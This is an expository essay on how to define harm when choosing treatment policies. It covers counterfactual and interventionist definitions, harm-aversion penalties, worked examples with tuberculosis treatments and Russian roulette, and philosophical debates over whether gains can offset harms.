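# Defining harm and choosing safe policies when several outcomes conflict

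## Background and a worked example

Doctors, governments and designers of automated systems often have to decide what to do for many people, such as which drug to prescribe, which job programme to fund or which version of a website to show. They usually choose the action with the highest average result, but that action can still leave some people worse off than they would have been without it. Work on defining this kind of harm and finding decision rules that limit it is growing in medicine and causal statistics (the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions).

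Most of that work assumes that a single number can describe how things turned out for a person, but often it can't. A new drug may shrink a tumour, cost the patient more money and leave them exhausted, and these effects will vary between patients, partly by chance. It is then unclear what it means to say that the drug left a given patient worse off, so a rule for avoiding harm is not well defined.

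### What an average can hide

Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, imagine the 20 members of Zeus's extended family as candidates for a heart transplant, and suppose that someone knows how each would fare with and without one. Ten die if all 20 get the transplant, and ten die if none do, so the average effect is zero. But six relatives die with the transplant who would have lived without it, and six live who would otherwise have died. Of the other eight, four survive either way and four die either way.

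More data will not remove this kind of cancellation. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* points out that when two equally large groups of patients in a clinical trial respond in opposite directions, the average effect tends towards zero, however powerful the trial and however good its data. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example from online business. A company shows some users its existing page and others a new one, and half of the users in each group click. The new page may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked from clicking and made everyone else click. The data fit both possibilities and everything in between, so Kallus refuses to call a change harmless merely because its average effect is zero.

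A policy with a positive average effect can still harm some people. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example in which four patients each receive either surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery for everyone on both occasions yields the highest total outcome, 30 points, but in half of the cases the patient does worse with surgery than with medication. If everyone has medication on the second occasion instead, the total falls to 29 and the share of such cases falls to a quarter. The loss of one point is small, but the example was built to illustrate the trade-off, and the loss may be larger in real data. Outside medicine, *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) mentions an education policy that raises average test scores but fails to reach some groups of pupils, or even sets them back, because access to it is unequal.

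Averages are still useful for choosing a policy. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026), Scauda, Freidling and Zhao write that it is often unrealistic to require that an intervention on a whole population harm nobody. They propose that the policymaker maximise the average benefit while keeping the harm below a stated limit. Applying that limit requires a way to count harm, which depends on a few concepts.

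### Potential outcomes, baselines and policies

A potential outcome is the result a person would have under a given action, whether or not anyone takes that action. Each person has one for every available action. Zeus's two potential outcomes are death with the transplant and survival without it. Once he has had the transplant, death is his actual outcome and survival stays hypothetical. Statisticians write Y(a) for the potential outcome under action a, so the effect of a new treatment on one person, compared with the standard treatment, is Y(new) − Y(standard).

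That difference has a definite value only if "under a given action" describes a single situation, and Hernán and Robins describe two ways it can fail to do so. First, one person's result may depend on what happens to others. Zeus might survive his transplant if Hera goes without one, but die from the upset if she gets one too. This is common with infectious diseases and school programmes, where people affect each other. Second, the action may come in several versions, as when one surgeon is more skilled than another. Most work on harm assumes that neither problem occurs.

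Even with both set aside, nobody can observe Y(new) and Y(standard) for the same person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a novel arithmetic programme or the standard one. The child then has a test score from the programme they took, but the score from the other will never exist. Holland argues that even flicking a light switch on and off to compare the results requires an assumption about how the light behaves from one moment to the next. That assumption would look doubtful if the light had been flickering by itself. Such assumptions are much less plausible for people than for lamps, because people age, learn and recover.

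Measuring harm as a difference also requires a baseline, which is the action used for comparison. Holland insists that an effect is always relative to some other cause, and the same is true of harm. When several treatments are available, *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) uses the existing standard of care as the baseline. Scauda and colleagues use whatever policy is already in place, and no treatment at all is another natural choice. The choice of baseline can change whether a treatment counts as harmful. Suppose a patient would score 4 with no treatment, 7 with standard care and 6 with a new drug. The new drug is a gain of 2 compared with no treatment but a loss of 1 compared with standard care.

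A policy is a rule for choosing an action for each person based on what the decision-maker knows about them, such as age, diagnosis or test results. It may specify a single action ("surgery for everyone under 60") or give each action a probability, as when a clinic short of a drug holds a lottery among eligible patients.

### Populations and distributions

The remaining terms describe groups of people. In Holland's set-up, a probability is the proportion of people for whom something holds, and an expected value is the average over all of them. The distribution of an outcome gives each value it can take and the share of people who have that value. For Zeus's family under the transplant, the distribution is one half death and one half survival.

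The average of everyone's individual effects equals the average outcome under the new action minus the average outcome under the old one. A researcher can therefore estimate the average effect by giving the new treatment to one randomly chosen group and standard care to another, then subtracting the second group's average outcome from the first's. Holland calls this the statistical solution to the Fundamental Problem. It provides an estimate for the population, but the effect on each individual remains unknown.

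A marginal distribution is the distribution of one quantity taken alone. In Zeus's family, half would die with the transplant and half would die without it. These two marginal distributions do not determine how many relatives the operation kills or saves. It could kill six and save six, change nothing for anyone, or reverse the fate of all 20. Telling these cases apart requires the joint distribution, which gives the share of people with each combination of outcomes, such as dying with the transplant and living without it. As Scauda and colleagues explain, a randomised trial identifies the marginal distributions of the potential outcomes but not their joint distribution.

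### When one number is not enough

Li and colleagues study reinforcement learning, in which software learns policies for long sequences of decisions. They measure the outcome as a single number, or scalar, and count a person as harmed when the chosen action gives a strictly lower number than the baseline would have given. In the closing discussion of their May 2026 paper, they note that this leaves out the several goals that real decisions tend to have, which may conflict, such as efficacy, financial cost and psychological well-being. They suggest representing the outcome as a random vector, which would allow a fuller definition of harm, but leave this to future work.

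A vector is an ordered list of numbers. The outcome vector of an action lists the action's results for one person, and each entry is called a component. The vector is random in the sense that it varies from person to person, so picking a person at random from the population also picks a vector at random. Chance may also affect one person's own results. It helps if higher numbers are better in every component, so cost is recorded as money saved.

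One example in the same paper is hard to capture with a single number. Li and colleagues cite a study by Wilt and colleagues (2017) that compared surgery with observation for early prostate cancer. They report that surgery did not improve survival and that it reduced quality of life for many patients. Survival and quality of life are two components. If surgery gave a man more years but made them less comfortable, the scalar definition couldn't classify his case until somebody had combined length and quality of life into one score, and how to combine them is a large part of the dispute.

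Averages also become harder to apply. *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects*, a review of methods for predicting who responds to a treatment, notes that patients in a trial may differ in many traits that affect both the main outcome and safety. It can then be unclear which patients the trial's overall balance of benefit and harm applies to, even among its participants.

In August 2026, three months after Li and colleagues, Scauda and colleagues left the same gap open but were more specific about what filling it would take. Someone would have to decide which comparisons of safety between actions matter, choose a utility function (a rule that turns an outcome vector into one number), and model how all the components vary together under all the actions. With three components and two actions, this means a joint distribution of six quantities, and only three of them can be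 observed in any one patient.

Li and colleagues also ask for new algorithms that can balance several goals. That work probably has to come later, because an algorithm cannot keep harm below a limit until someone has decided which outcome vectors count as harm.

### A new drug and four types of patient

In an invented example, a new drug replaces standard care, which is the baseline. There are four equally common types of patient, and the outcome vector has three components: efficacy, savings and well-being. Each row of the table gives the change for one type, meaning the outcome vector under the new drug minus the outcome vector under standard care.

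Original version:

| Patient type | Efficacy | Savings | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4 | −1 | +1 |
| Type 2 | +3 | −1 | −2 |
| Type 3 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Type 4 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Mean | +2 | −1 | +0.25 |

A type 2 patient might score (5, 6, 7) under standard care and (8, 5, 5) under the new drug, a difference of (+3, −1, −2). The drug works better for this patient, but it costs one point more and lowers their well-being by two points. The extra cost is the same for everybody. Efficacy falls only for type 3 patients, and well-being falls only for type 2.

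Adding up a row of the table assumes that a point of efficacy is worth as much as a point of savings, and nothing in the table implies this.

A conventional comparison would report the bottom row, where efficacy goes up by (4 + 3 − 2 + 3)/4 = 2 points, well-being goes up slightly and savings go down. No type of patient has these changes. Type 4 comes closest, while types 2 and 3 differ greatly from the bottom row, in different directions.

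Now let types 2 and 3 trade their changes in well-being, and leave everything else alone.

Swapped version:

| Patient type | Efficacy | Savings | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4 | −1 | +1 |
| Type 2 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Type 3 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Type 4 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Mean | +2 | −1 | +0.25 |

Each component, taken alone, has the same distribution of changes in both versions. Efficacy changes by +4 for a quarter of patients, +3 for half and −2 for the remaining quarter. Savings change by −1 for everyone. Well-being changes by +1 for three quarters of patients and −2 for one quarter. The mean changes are therefore also equal, and someone who saw only a separate summary of each component could not distinguish the two versions.

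The joint distribution differs between the two versions. In the original version, the loss of efficacy and the loss of well-being fall on different people. In the swapped version, type 3 bears both losses, and type 2 now gains on everything except money. Whether the swap makes the drug more harmful, less harmful or neither depends on the definition of harm.

In practice, nobody could fill in these tables, because a patient's type is unknown and each patient's outcome is observed under only one treatment. If a type 2 patient takes the new drug, the clinic observes (8, 5, 5) but not the (5, 6, 7) that standard care would have produced. Under standard care, the reverse would be true. A large randomised trial would give a researcher a good estimate of the bottom row, since that row is a difference between averages. The four rows above it require both outcome vectors for the same patient, which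 are known here only because the patients are invented.

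## Harm measured on a single outcome

Suppose efficacy were the only outcome that mattered for the new drug in the example. The four types of patient would then have changes of +4, +3, −2 and +3, so only type 3 would be worse off. Even in this simpler setting, researchers disagree about whether to define harm by individual results or by average results.

### The harm rate and the harm value

Counterfactual harm is the kind that Li and colleagues count, where a person does worse under the chosen action a than under the baseline a′. The harm rate is the share of such people in the population:

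Harm rate = P(Y(a) < Y(a′))

The harm value is the average size of the loss, counting people who lose nothing as zero:

Harm value = E[max(0, Y(a′) − Y(a))]

For efficacy alone, the new drug has a harm rate of 1/4 and a harm value of 2/4 = 0.5 points. If type 3 patients lost 20 points instead of 2, the harm rate would stay at 1/4 but the harm value would rise to 5 points. A drug that lowered everyone's efficacy score by 0.01 points would have the highest possible harm rate, 1, but a harm value of only 0.01 points.

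Benefit is defined the same way, as the average gain when everyone who doesn't gain counts as zero. The drug's benefit on efficacy is (4 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5 points. Subtracting the harm of 0.5 points leaves the average effect, 2 points.

### Subtracting harm from utility

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) prove in *Counterfactual Harm* that, in general, an action's expected utility minus the baseline's equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. Anyone who maximises expected utility will therefore accept any increase in expected harm if expected benefit increases by slightly more.

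Their remedy is to subtract harm a second time. They replace the utility U with

V = U − λh

where h is the expected loss compared with a default action (their term for the baseline) and λ is a number they call harm aversion. At λ = 0 this is ordinary expected utility. At λ = 1, each additional point of harm needs two additional points of benefit to make up for it.

One of their examples is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%, but the first kills no one, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated. If survival scores 1 and death scores 0, V is 0.8 for the first treatment and 0.8 − 0.1λ for the second, so the first has the higher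 V whenever harm aversion, λ, is positive. Richens and colleagues say that doctors also prefer the first treatment.

They also applied the penalty to a statistical model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the baseline. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and a harm aversion of 100 lowered it to 17.3 mg. Some doses below the best one cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. These results depend on how the model describes variation between patients, since nobody observed the same patient's response at every dose. Harm here means only that symptoms improved less than they would have without the drug, so it excludes side effects.

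Li and colleagues use a similar penalty but subtract a multiple of the harm rate, so their rule penalizes a small loss as much as a large one.

### What the baseline does

Richens and colleagues start from a definition common in philosophy, in which an action harms a person if, on balance, she would have been better off without it. This wording suggests a comparison with doing nothing, but they allow other baselines because the natural comparison depends on the question. The baseline might be a placebo for the harm done by a medicine, and would be standard clinical practice for the harm done by a negligent doctor.

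In one example, an investor named Alice has put $80 into the stock market, and her return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return. Compared with leaving the investment alone, the trade never harms her, even if the market falls and she loses money. If the baseline were cancelling the investment and refunding her $80, the same trade would harm her whenever her original return was below $70. This happens about 38% of the time if returns are normally distributed.

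The example also shows how harm aversion differs from risk aversion. An assistant that penalised the variance of Alice's return would never make the $10 trade, because the trade leaves the variance unchanged. With a large enough penalty, it would cancel the investment to remove the variance, even though this would lower her expected return. An assistant that penalised harm relative to leaving the investment alone would never lower her expected return.

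A baseline can be a level of utility instead of an action. Richens and colleagues describe a rival definition by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, under which an action is harmful if it leaves the person below a default level of utility and another available action would have been better for them. Richens and colleagues object that this definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for models like the one for aripiprazole.

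### Harm as a lower expected utility

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, set counterfactual harm beside a second definition, which they call interventionist harm. It occurs when a patient receives a treatment whose expected utility, for patients like them, is lower than that of the baseline:

E[U(a) | L = l] < E[U(a′) | L = l]

L stands for the patient's relevant features. Doctors can measure these before treatment, and they know which option has the better average result for patients who share them.

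The two definitions can classify the same patient differently. Under the interventionist definition, a patient is harmed if she receives the treatment that is worse on average for patients like her, even if she is one of the few it saves. A patient who dies on the better treatment but would have lived on the other is harmed only under the counterfactual definition. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medical ethics often follows the interventionist definition. Trials regularly show that two treatments are about equally good, and a doctor who prescribes either then meets the standard of due care, although each may kill some patients whom the other would have saved.

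With a binary outcome such as survival, both definitions lead to the same choice as long as a death caused counts exactly as much as a death prevented. The survivors under a new treatment are the people who live either way plus those it saves. The survivors under the baseline are the people who live either way plus those the new treatment would kill. Subtracting the second group from the first gives

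P(saved) − P(killed) = P(survival under new treatment) − P(survival under baseline)

A randomised trial can estimate the right-hand side. The treatment saves more people than it kills exactly when it raises the survival rate.

The agreement ends when losses count for more than gains. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, start from the trolley problem, in which a driver can turn a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. They ask whether killing is worse than letting die, and note that a doctor may see a death caused by a drug as worse than a death the drug could have prevented. Let u_g be the value of saving a patient, u_l the cost of killing one and c the cost of the treatment itself. The expected gain from treating is then

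u_g × (average effect) + (u_g − u_l) × P(killed) − c

If u_g and u_l are equal, the middle term disappears, leaving only the average effect and the cost. If u_l is larger, the decision depends on the share of patients the treatment kills, which a trial cannot measure. Sarvet and Stensrud mention a more general condition, gain equality, which requires that treating one patient whom the treatment would save and one whom it would kill has the same total value as treating one who lives either way and one who dies either way.

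In Zeus's family of 20, the transplant saves six relatives and kills six. If a death caused counts twice as much as a death prevented, and we ignore the cost of surgery, the transplant's score is 6 − 12 = −6 and the family should refuse it. The score would be 0 if the transplant changed nobody's fate, and 10 − 20 = −10 if it reversed the fate of all 20. The average effect is zero in all three cases, so the interventionist is indifferent in each.

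### Three treatments for tuberculosis

The equation for survival requires that there be only two outcomes and two treatments. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented example with six outcomes and three treatments for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. The table gives the share of patients with each outcome, from worst to best.

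| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Extensively drug-resistant disease | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3. Multidrug-resistant disease | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent disease | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6. Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

The rule under test is to switch to a new treatment if it benefits at least as many patients as it harms.

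The first comparison is between strong antibiotics and no treatment. Half of the patients on strong antibiotics get outcome 5, which is better than any outcome without treatment, so all of them benefit. The other half get outcome 2 and benefit only if they would otherwise have died, which could be true of anywhere from 0 to 1/6 of all patients. Therefore, between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients benefit and between 1/3 and 1/2 are harmed, so the rule allows the switch.

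The rule also approves switching from strong antibiotics to weak ones, because between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients would do better. Half of the patients would get outcome 2 on strong antibiotics, and all of them would do better on weak ones. The other half would get outcome 5 on strong antibiotics, and they would do better only if weak ones cured them without side effects, which could again be true of anywhere between none and 1/6 of all patients.

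The last comparison is between weak antibiotics and no treatment. A patient is worse off on weak antibiotics if they get multidrug-resistant disease but would have had latent disease untreated. Each of these outcomes occurs in 5/6 of patients under its respective policy, so the two must overlap in at least 5/6 + 5/6 − 1 = 2/3 of patients and can overlap in at most 5/6. Weak antibiotics therefore harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients compared with no treatment. Under the rule, the patient would then switch back to no treatment, where they started before the two earlier switches.

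Such a ranking is intransitive, meaning that B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, but C is worse than A. This would happen even if each patient's results under the three treatments were statistically independent. The first two switches would each benefit 7/12 of patients, and going back to no treatment would benefit 25/36. Sawant and Stensrud find that only a perfect negative correlation removes the intransitivity, because half of patients then benefit and half are harmed.

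They blame the rule for counting people and ignoring how much each person gains or loses. Avoiding death and avoiding side effects each count as one benefit. Giving harm a larger weight does not solve this. If a harm counts more than twice as much as a benefit, the rule rejects giving strong antibiotics to an untreated patient and switching a patient from strong antibiotics to weak ones. It also rejects stopping strong antibiotics for a patient already on them, so the choice between strong antibiotics and no treatment depends on which is already in place.

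Expected utility cannot produce a cycle, because it gives each treatment one number. But somebody has to choose the scale. Sawant and Stensrud try three, all of which respect the order of the outcomes:

| Utility of outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.17 | 6 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.67 | 5 | 5.83 |

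The treatments tie on the first scale. On the second, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst, and the third reverses this order. Sawant and Stensrud say that a suitable scale can produce any ranking of the three treatments. Interventionist harm avoids the cycle, but it ranks the treatments well only if the scale is well chosen.

Sawant and Stensrud call the order of the six outcomes uncontroversial, but it already combines survival, infection, drug resistance and side effects. Ranking outcome 5 above outcome 4 requires a judgment that a cure is worth a long period of nausea. The list also omits some side effects. In the example, strong antibiotics make every patient nauseous, including the half who end up with extensively drug-resistant disease, but outcome 2 includes only the resistance.

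### Russian roulette

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) argue against giving losses more weight, using an example with only two outcomes. A player must fire one of two revolvers at himself. Each revolver holds one bullet, but the first, which is the status quo, has six chambers and the second has seven. He should obviously switch to the second.

Assume that the two spins are independent. Of 42 equally likely combinations, the player survives with either gun in 30 and dies with either in 1. In 6 he would die with the first gun and live with the second, so switching saves him. In 5 he would live with the first and die with the second, so switching kills him. If being saved is worth half a point and being killed costs a full point, the value of switching is

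0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

The rule tells him to keep the more dangerous gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil want to keep the larger weight on losses, so they change the potential outcomes instead. They give the player a probability of survival with each gun, 5/6 with the first and 6/7 with the second, rather than a fixed fate. They average over the spin before applying the weights. Switching then raises his chance of survival and has a positive value, 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

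Gelman and Mikhaeil don't think that averaging first is always right. Suppose one antidote for a deadly snakebite fails in the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and a second fails in the 1/7 with an unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as in the revolver example, but switching antidotes now kills particular people because of a trait they already have. Giving losses more weight may make sense here. They conclude that a rule about doing no harm has to specify which part of the variation comes from differences between people and which part is chance.

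Both the objection and the remedy have their critics. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, apply the same numbers to a judge's bail decision. Out of 42 people arrested, 35 would not be rearrested if the judge released them without bail, and 36 would not be rearrested if the judge required cash bail. If the outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents six rearrests and causes five. A judge could reasonably choose release if they thought it worse for the state to cause a crime through coercion than to fail to prevent one. Koch and colleagues conclude that the roulette result looks absurd because this weighting of harms doesn't suit roulette.

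They also show that averaging first does not give a unique answer. When outcomes can only be 0 or 1, half a point for being saved and minus one for being killed can be written as

0.5 × (1 − Y(a′)) × Y(a) − Y(a′) × (1 − Y(a))

This formula agrees with Gelman and Mikhaeil's rule in all four possible cases. But with the probabilities 5/6 and 6/7, it again gives −1/21. Someone who wants to average first must therefore also justify a particular way of extending the rule from outcomes to probabilities.

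A related question is whether a person has a definite outcome under an action nobody took. Judea Pearl's theory of counterfactuals assumes that causes fully determine their effects, an assumption the statistician Philip Dawid considers unwarranted. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) offers a compromise that keeps counterfactuals but allows them to be probabilistic, and it discusses the two revolvers as an example.

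### The dispute over counterfactuals

Mueller and Pearl defend counterfactual harm and, according to Sarvet and Stensrud's (2024) *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, strongly object to the idea that a rational decision-maker could use the interventionist approach and ignore counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the two analyses of harm always agree, and that supporters and opponents of counterfactuals will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. This reply helps little when losses count for more than gains, because the two approaches can then lead to different treatments.

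Mueller and Pearl also propose combining trial data with data on patients who chose their own treatment, which can narrow the possible range of the harm rate. Sarvet and Stensrud show that these data can help an interventionist too, because the treatment a patient would choose may carry information about their health that a doctor can use. They prove that adding these data improves interventionist decisions exactly when it raises the lower limit on the harm rate.

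Richens and colleagues give a different argument for counterfactuals. One could try to avoid harm without counterfactuals by adjusting the utilities, for instance by counting a death after the second of their two treatments as worse than a death after the first. They prove that, under mild conditions, for any fixed adjustment of this kind there is some change in how outcomes arise that would lead the adjusted rule to pick a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely. It also relies on their own definition of harm, so it will not persuade someone who rejects that definition.

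Dawid and Stephen Senn reject the counterfactual approach. Sarvet and Stensrud quote them as calling it "dangerously misguided" and warning that it will do real harm in practice. Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but they raise two serious objections to the counterfactual one.

First, the counterfactual approach generally leads to more deaths. A policymaker who uses it in effect minimises deaths subject to limits on how many people the treatment kills and how many it fails to save. An interventionist minimises deaths without those limits, so the policymaker can at best match that result. In the roulette example, keeping the first gun leads to one extra death for every 42 players. Supporters can answer that they care about how people die as well as how many do, but they should then state how many extra deaths they would accept.

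The second objection is that public policy would rest on facts about individuals that nobody can confirm by observation. When a patient dies after treatment, we can almost never learn whether they would have lived without it. Supporters sometimes point to the law, where liability for malpractice depends on whether the patient would have been fine "but for" the doctor's actions. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that, on one reading, this test requires certainty that the patient would die with the treatment and live without it. An interventionist can express that as two separate probabilities, death with treatment and survival without it, both equal to one.

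### What the cycle rules out

Gelman and Mikhaeil warn that rules based on unrealised outcomes can lead to a money pump, a series of trades that someone accepts one by one and that leaves them worse off overall. The tuberculosis cycle allows this, because a patient who paid a small fee for each approved switch would end up with no treatment and less money.

Koch and colleagues argue that counterfactual preferences can be coherent. They prove that expected counterfactual utility satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, when preferences are over complete descriptions of a case, which include the action taken and the outcome under every available action. Preferences can form cycles when the value of a treatment depends on which alternative is available, and they say that Sawant and Stensrud's comparisons are of this kind. Their proof does not give a reason to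 adopt counterfactual preferences.

In the tuberculosis example, the baseline changes with every comparison. Using no treatment as the baseline throughout gives a consistent order, with harm rates of 0 for no treatment, 1/3 to 1/2 for strong antibiotics and 2/3 to 5/6 for weak ones. But harm cannot be the only criterion, because the baseline always has a harm rate of zero. A doctor who only wanted to avoid harm would leave every patient untreated, and a sixth of them would die.

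Harm works better as a limit or a penalty. Suppose a hospital maximises expected utility but rejects any treatment that might harm more than half of patients compared with no treatment. It can then prescribe strong antibiotics but not weak ones. It would prescribe strong antibiotics on the second utility scale and nothing on the third.

With a penalty, the size of each loss also matters. On the second scale, each patient harmed by strong antibiotics loses two points, which gives a harm value between 0.67 and 1. Weak antibiotics harm many more patients, but each loses only one point, so the harm value is between 0.67 and 0.83. At λ = 1, strong antibiotics score between 5 and 5.33, weak antibiotics between 4.17 and 4.33, and no treatment 4.17.

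In practice the baseline may change, since a treatment that a hospital adopts becomes its new standard of care. A penalty on the harm value still prevents cycles. The current treatment does no harm relative to itself, so the hospital switches only if a new treatment's expected utility is higher by more than the penalty. Each switch therefore raises expected utility, and no series of switches can lead back to the start. The starting treatment can still determine where the hospital ends up. On the first scale, where all three treatments score 3.5, a hospital with any positive harm aversion would keep whichever treatment it already uses.

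## Can a gain in one respect cancel a harm in another?

Compared with standard care, the new drug gives type 2 patients three more points of efficacy and two fewer points of well-being. It also scores one point lower on savings, though someone other than the patient may pay for that. Whether the drug harms these patients depends on whether the gain can cancel the loss. Philosophers have mostly studied this question using simpler cases, in which someone hurts a person while helping them.

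They distinguish pro tanto harm, which makes someone worse off in some respect, from overall harm, which makes someone worse off on balance. In an example from Carlson (2018), someone saves a man's life but breaks his leg. The broken leg is a pro tanto harm, although the man is much better off overall. Similarly, the drug does type 2 patients pro tanto harm by lowering their well-being, whatever it does for their disease.

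"Cancel" is also ambiguous. It can mean that no harm remains once we count the gain, or that the harm remains but the gain justifies it. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003) criticises a paper by the legal scholar Leo Katz for not separating these two ideas clearly enough. Someone can consistently believe that a surgeon's incision harms the patient and that the surgeon was right to make it.

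### The case for offsetting

The best-known defender of offsetting is the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who developed his theory of harm in *Harm to Others* (1984) and several essays. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out.
2. All of a person's interests combine into one overall interest.
3. An action harms a person only if it leaves their overall interest in a worse condition than it would otherwise have been in.
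4. An action that sets back one interest therefore does not harm the person if it advances their other interests by more.

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg describes a person's overall interest as the harmonious advancement of all their separate interests. Some of these are "welfare interests" in things people need whatever their goals are, such as health and enough money. Others are long-range goals, such as raising a family or writing a book. A setback to health matters partly because it gets in the way of these goals.

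In Feinberg's *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, a rescuer can save someone's life only by breaking their arm. Feinberg accepts that the broken arm is a harmful condition but denies that the rescuer has harmed the person, because the rescue outweighs the injury. He uses the case to think about lawsuits over the birth of a child with a severe disability. As an MIT OpenCourseWare handout summarises the analogy, holding parents or doctors liable for the child's burdens would be like holding the rescuer liable for the broken arm.

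If we leave cost aside for now, whether the drug harms type 2 patients overall depends on how much efficacy is worth relative to well-being. If a point of efficacy is worth a point of well-being, the gain of three points in efficacy outweighs the loss of two in well-being, and the drug does them no overall harm. If it is worth only half a point, the gain is worth 1.5 and the drug harms them overall. Feinberg's argument assumes that some such exchange rate exists, which other philosophers dispute.

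Many philosophers now discuss offsetting in terms of the counterfactual comparative account of harm, the definition Richens and colleagues start from. On this account, an event harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, takes "without it" to mean in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur, which is roughly how things would have gone with as little else changed as possible. The comparison covers the person's whole well-being.

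The comparative account does not by itself require offsetting. *What it means for an event to harm* gives a version of the account for pro tanto harm, in which an event harms someone if they would have been better off in some respect without it. On this version, the drug harms type 2 patients no matter how well it works. A defender of offsetting must also claim that the overall comparison is the one that matters.

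Philosophers also disagree about whether the account is sound. Ben Bradley argued in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that it faces counterexamples that seem fatal, although no rival has gained much support. De Villiers-Botha writes, in a reply to Hanna also titled *Harm*, that Bradley considers the account the most plausible available but thinks it fails on omission and pre-emption. The omission problem is that the account seems to count a mere failure to benefit someone as a harm. If Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been, but Batman doesn't seem to have harmed him. The pre-emption problem is that the account can miss a real harm. Suppose a gang abducts a model on the eve of a pageant she would have won, and a second gang would otherwise have done the same. The first gang has plainly harmed her, but she is no worse off than she would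 have been without it.

*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem 2012) defends the account against five objections, including that it makes it hard to see how we could harm someone while benefiting them. Klocksiem later answered the omission problem by distinguishing whether there is harm from whether an agent has done harm. In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for that answer.

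A hospital can avoid both of Bradley's problems by fixing standard care as the baseline. Giving a patient standard care then never counts as harm, even if a better drug exists. A doctor who prescribes a bad drug does harm even if a colleague would have prescribed it anyway. This is a practical choice about what to count as harm, and it doesn't settle the philosophical dispute.

### Doubts about a single overall interest

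Perry rejects the second step of Feinberg's argument. He considers welfare and autonomy as candidates for the one overall interest and doubts that our ordinary concept of harm reduces to either. We tend to treat injuries to different parts of the body as distinct harms, even though they set back much the same interests. He concludes that the rescuer did harm the person whose arm he broke.

He also discusses a standard puzzle about a negligent taxi driver. On the way to the airport, the driver hits another car and breaks his passenger's leg. The passenger misses a flight that crashes and kills everyone on board. If a benefit can cancel a harm, the driver seems not to have harmed the passenger at all. Feinberg tried to avoid this result by saying that the driver had harmed the passenger during the time before the plane crashed. After the crash, he said, the driver was still justly liable for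 the injury, because only a fluke had cut that time short. Perry replies that limiting the harm to the time before the crash is arbitrary, because if the saved life cancels the broken leg, it should do so from the start.

The taxi case is less of a problem for drug treatments, since their benefits and side effects don't occur together by coincidence. Perry's appeal to ordinary language supports calling the broken arm a harm, but a hospital deciding whether to approve a drug still needs some way to weigh such a harm against the benefit.

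On Perry's own view, an action harms a person only if it leaves one of their interests worse off than before. This could change the verdict on type 2 patients, who score 7 for well-being under standard care and 5 with the new drug. If they scored 4 before treatment, the drug raised their well-being by one point. Perry would call the two-point shortfall from standard care a failure to confer a benefit, as he does when a negligent doctor improves a patient's condition by less than she should have. He makes a tentative exception for treatments that interfere with the body's natural tendency to heal. If the patients had instead started at 7, the drug would have lowered their well-being, and the gain in efficacy would not cancel that harm.

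### Shiffrin's objection

Seana Shiffrin, in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), also counts it as a harm when a rescuer breaks someone's arm, but she rejects comparison altogether. She thinks harming someone mainly involves imposing a condition that interferes with their efforts to live a life of their own, or one strongly at odds with what they would rationally want. Pain, illness, disability and usually death all qualify. The broken arm hurts and doesn't work, so breaking it was a harm even though the rescue left the person better off.

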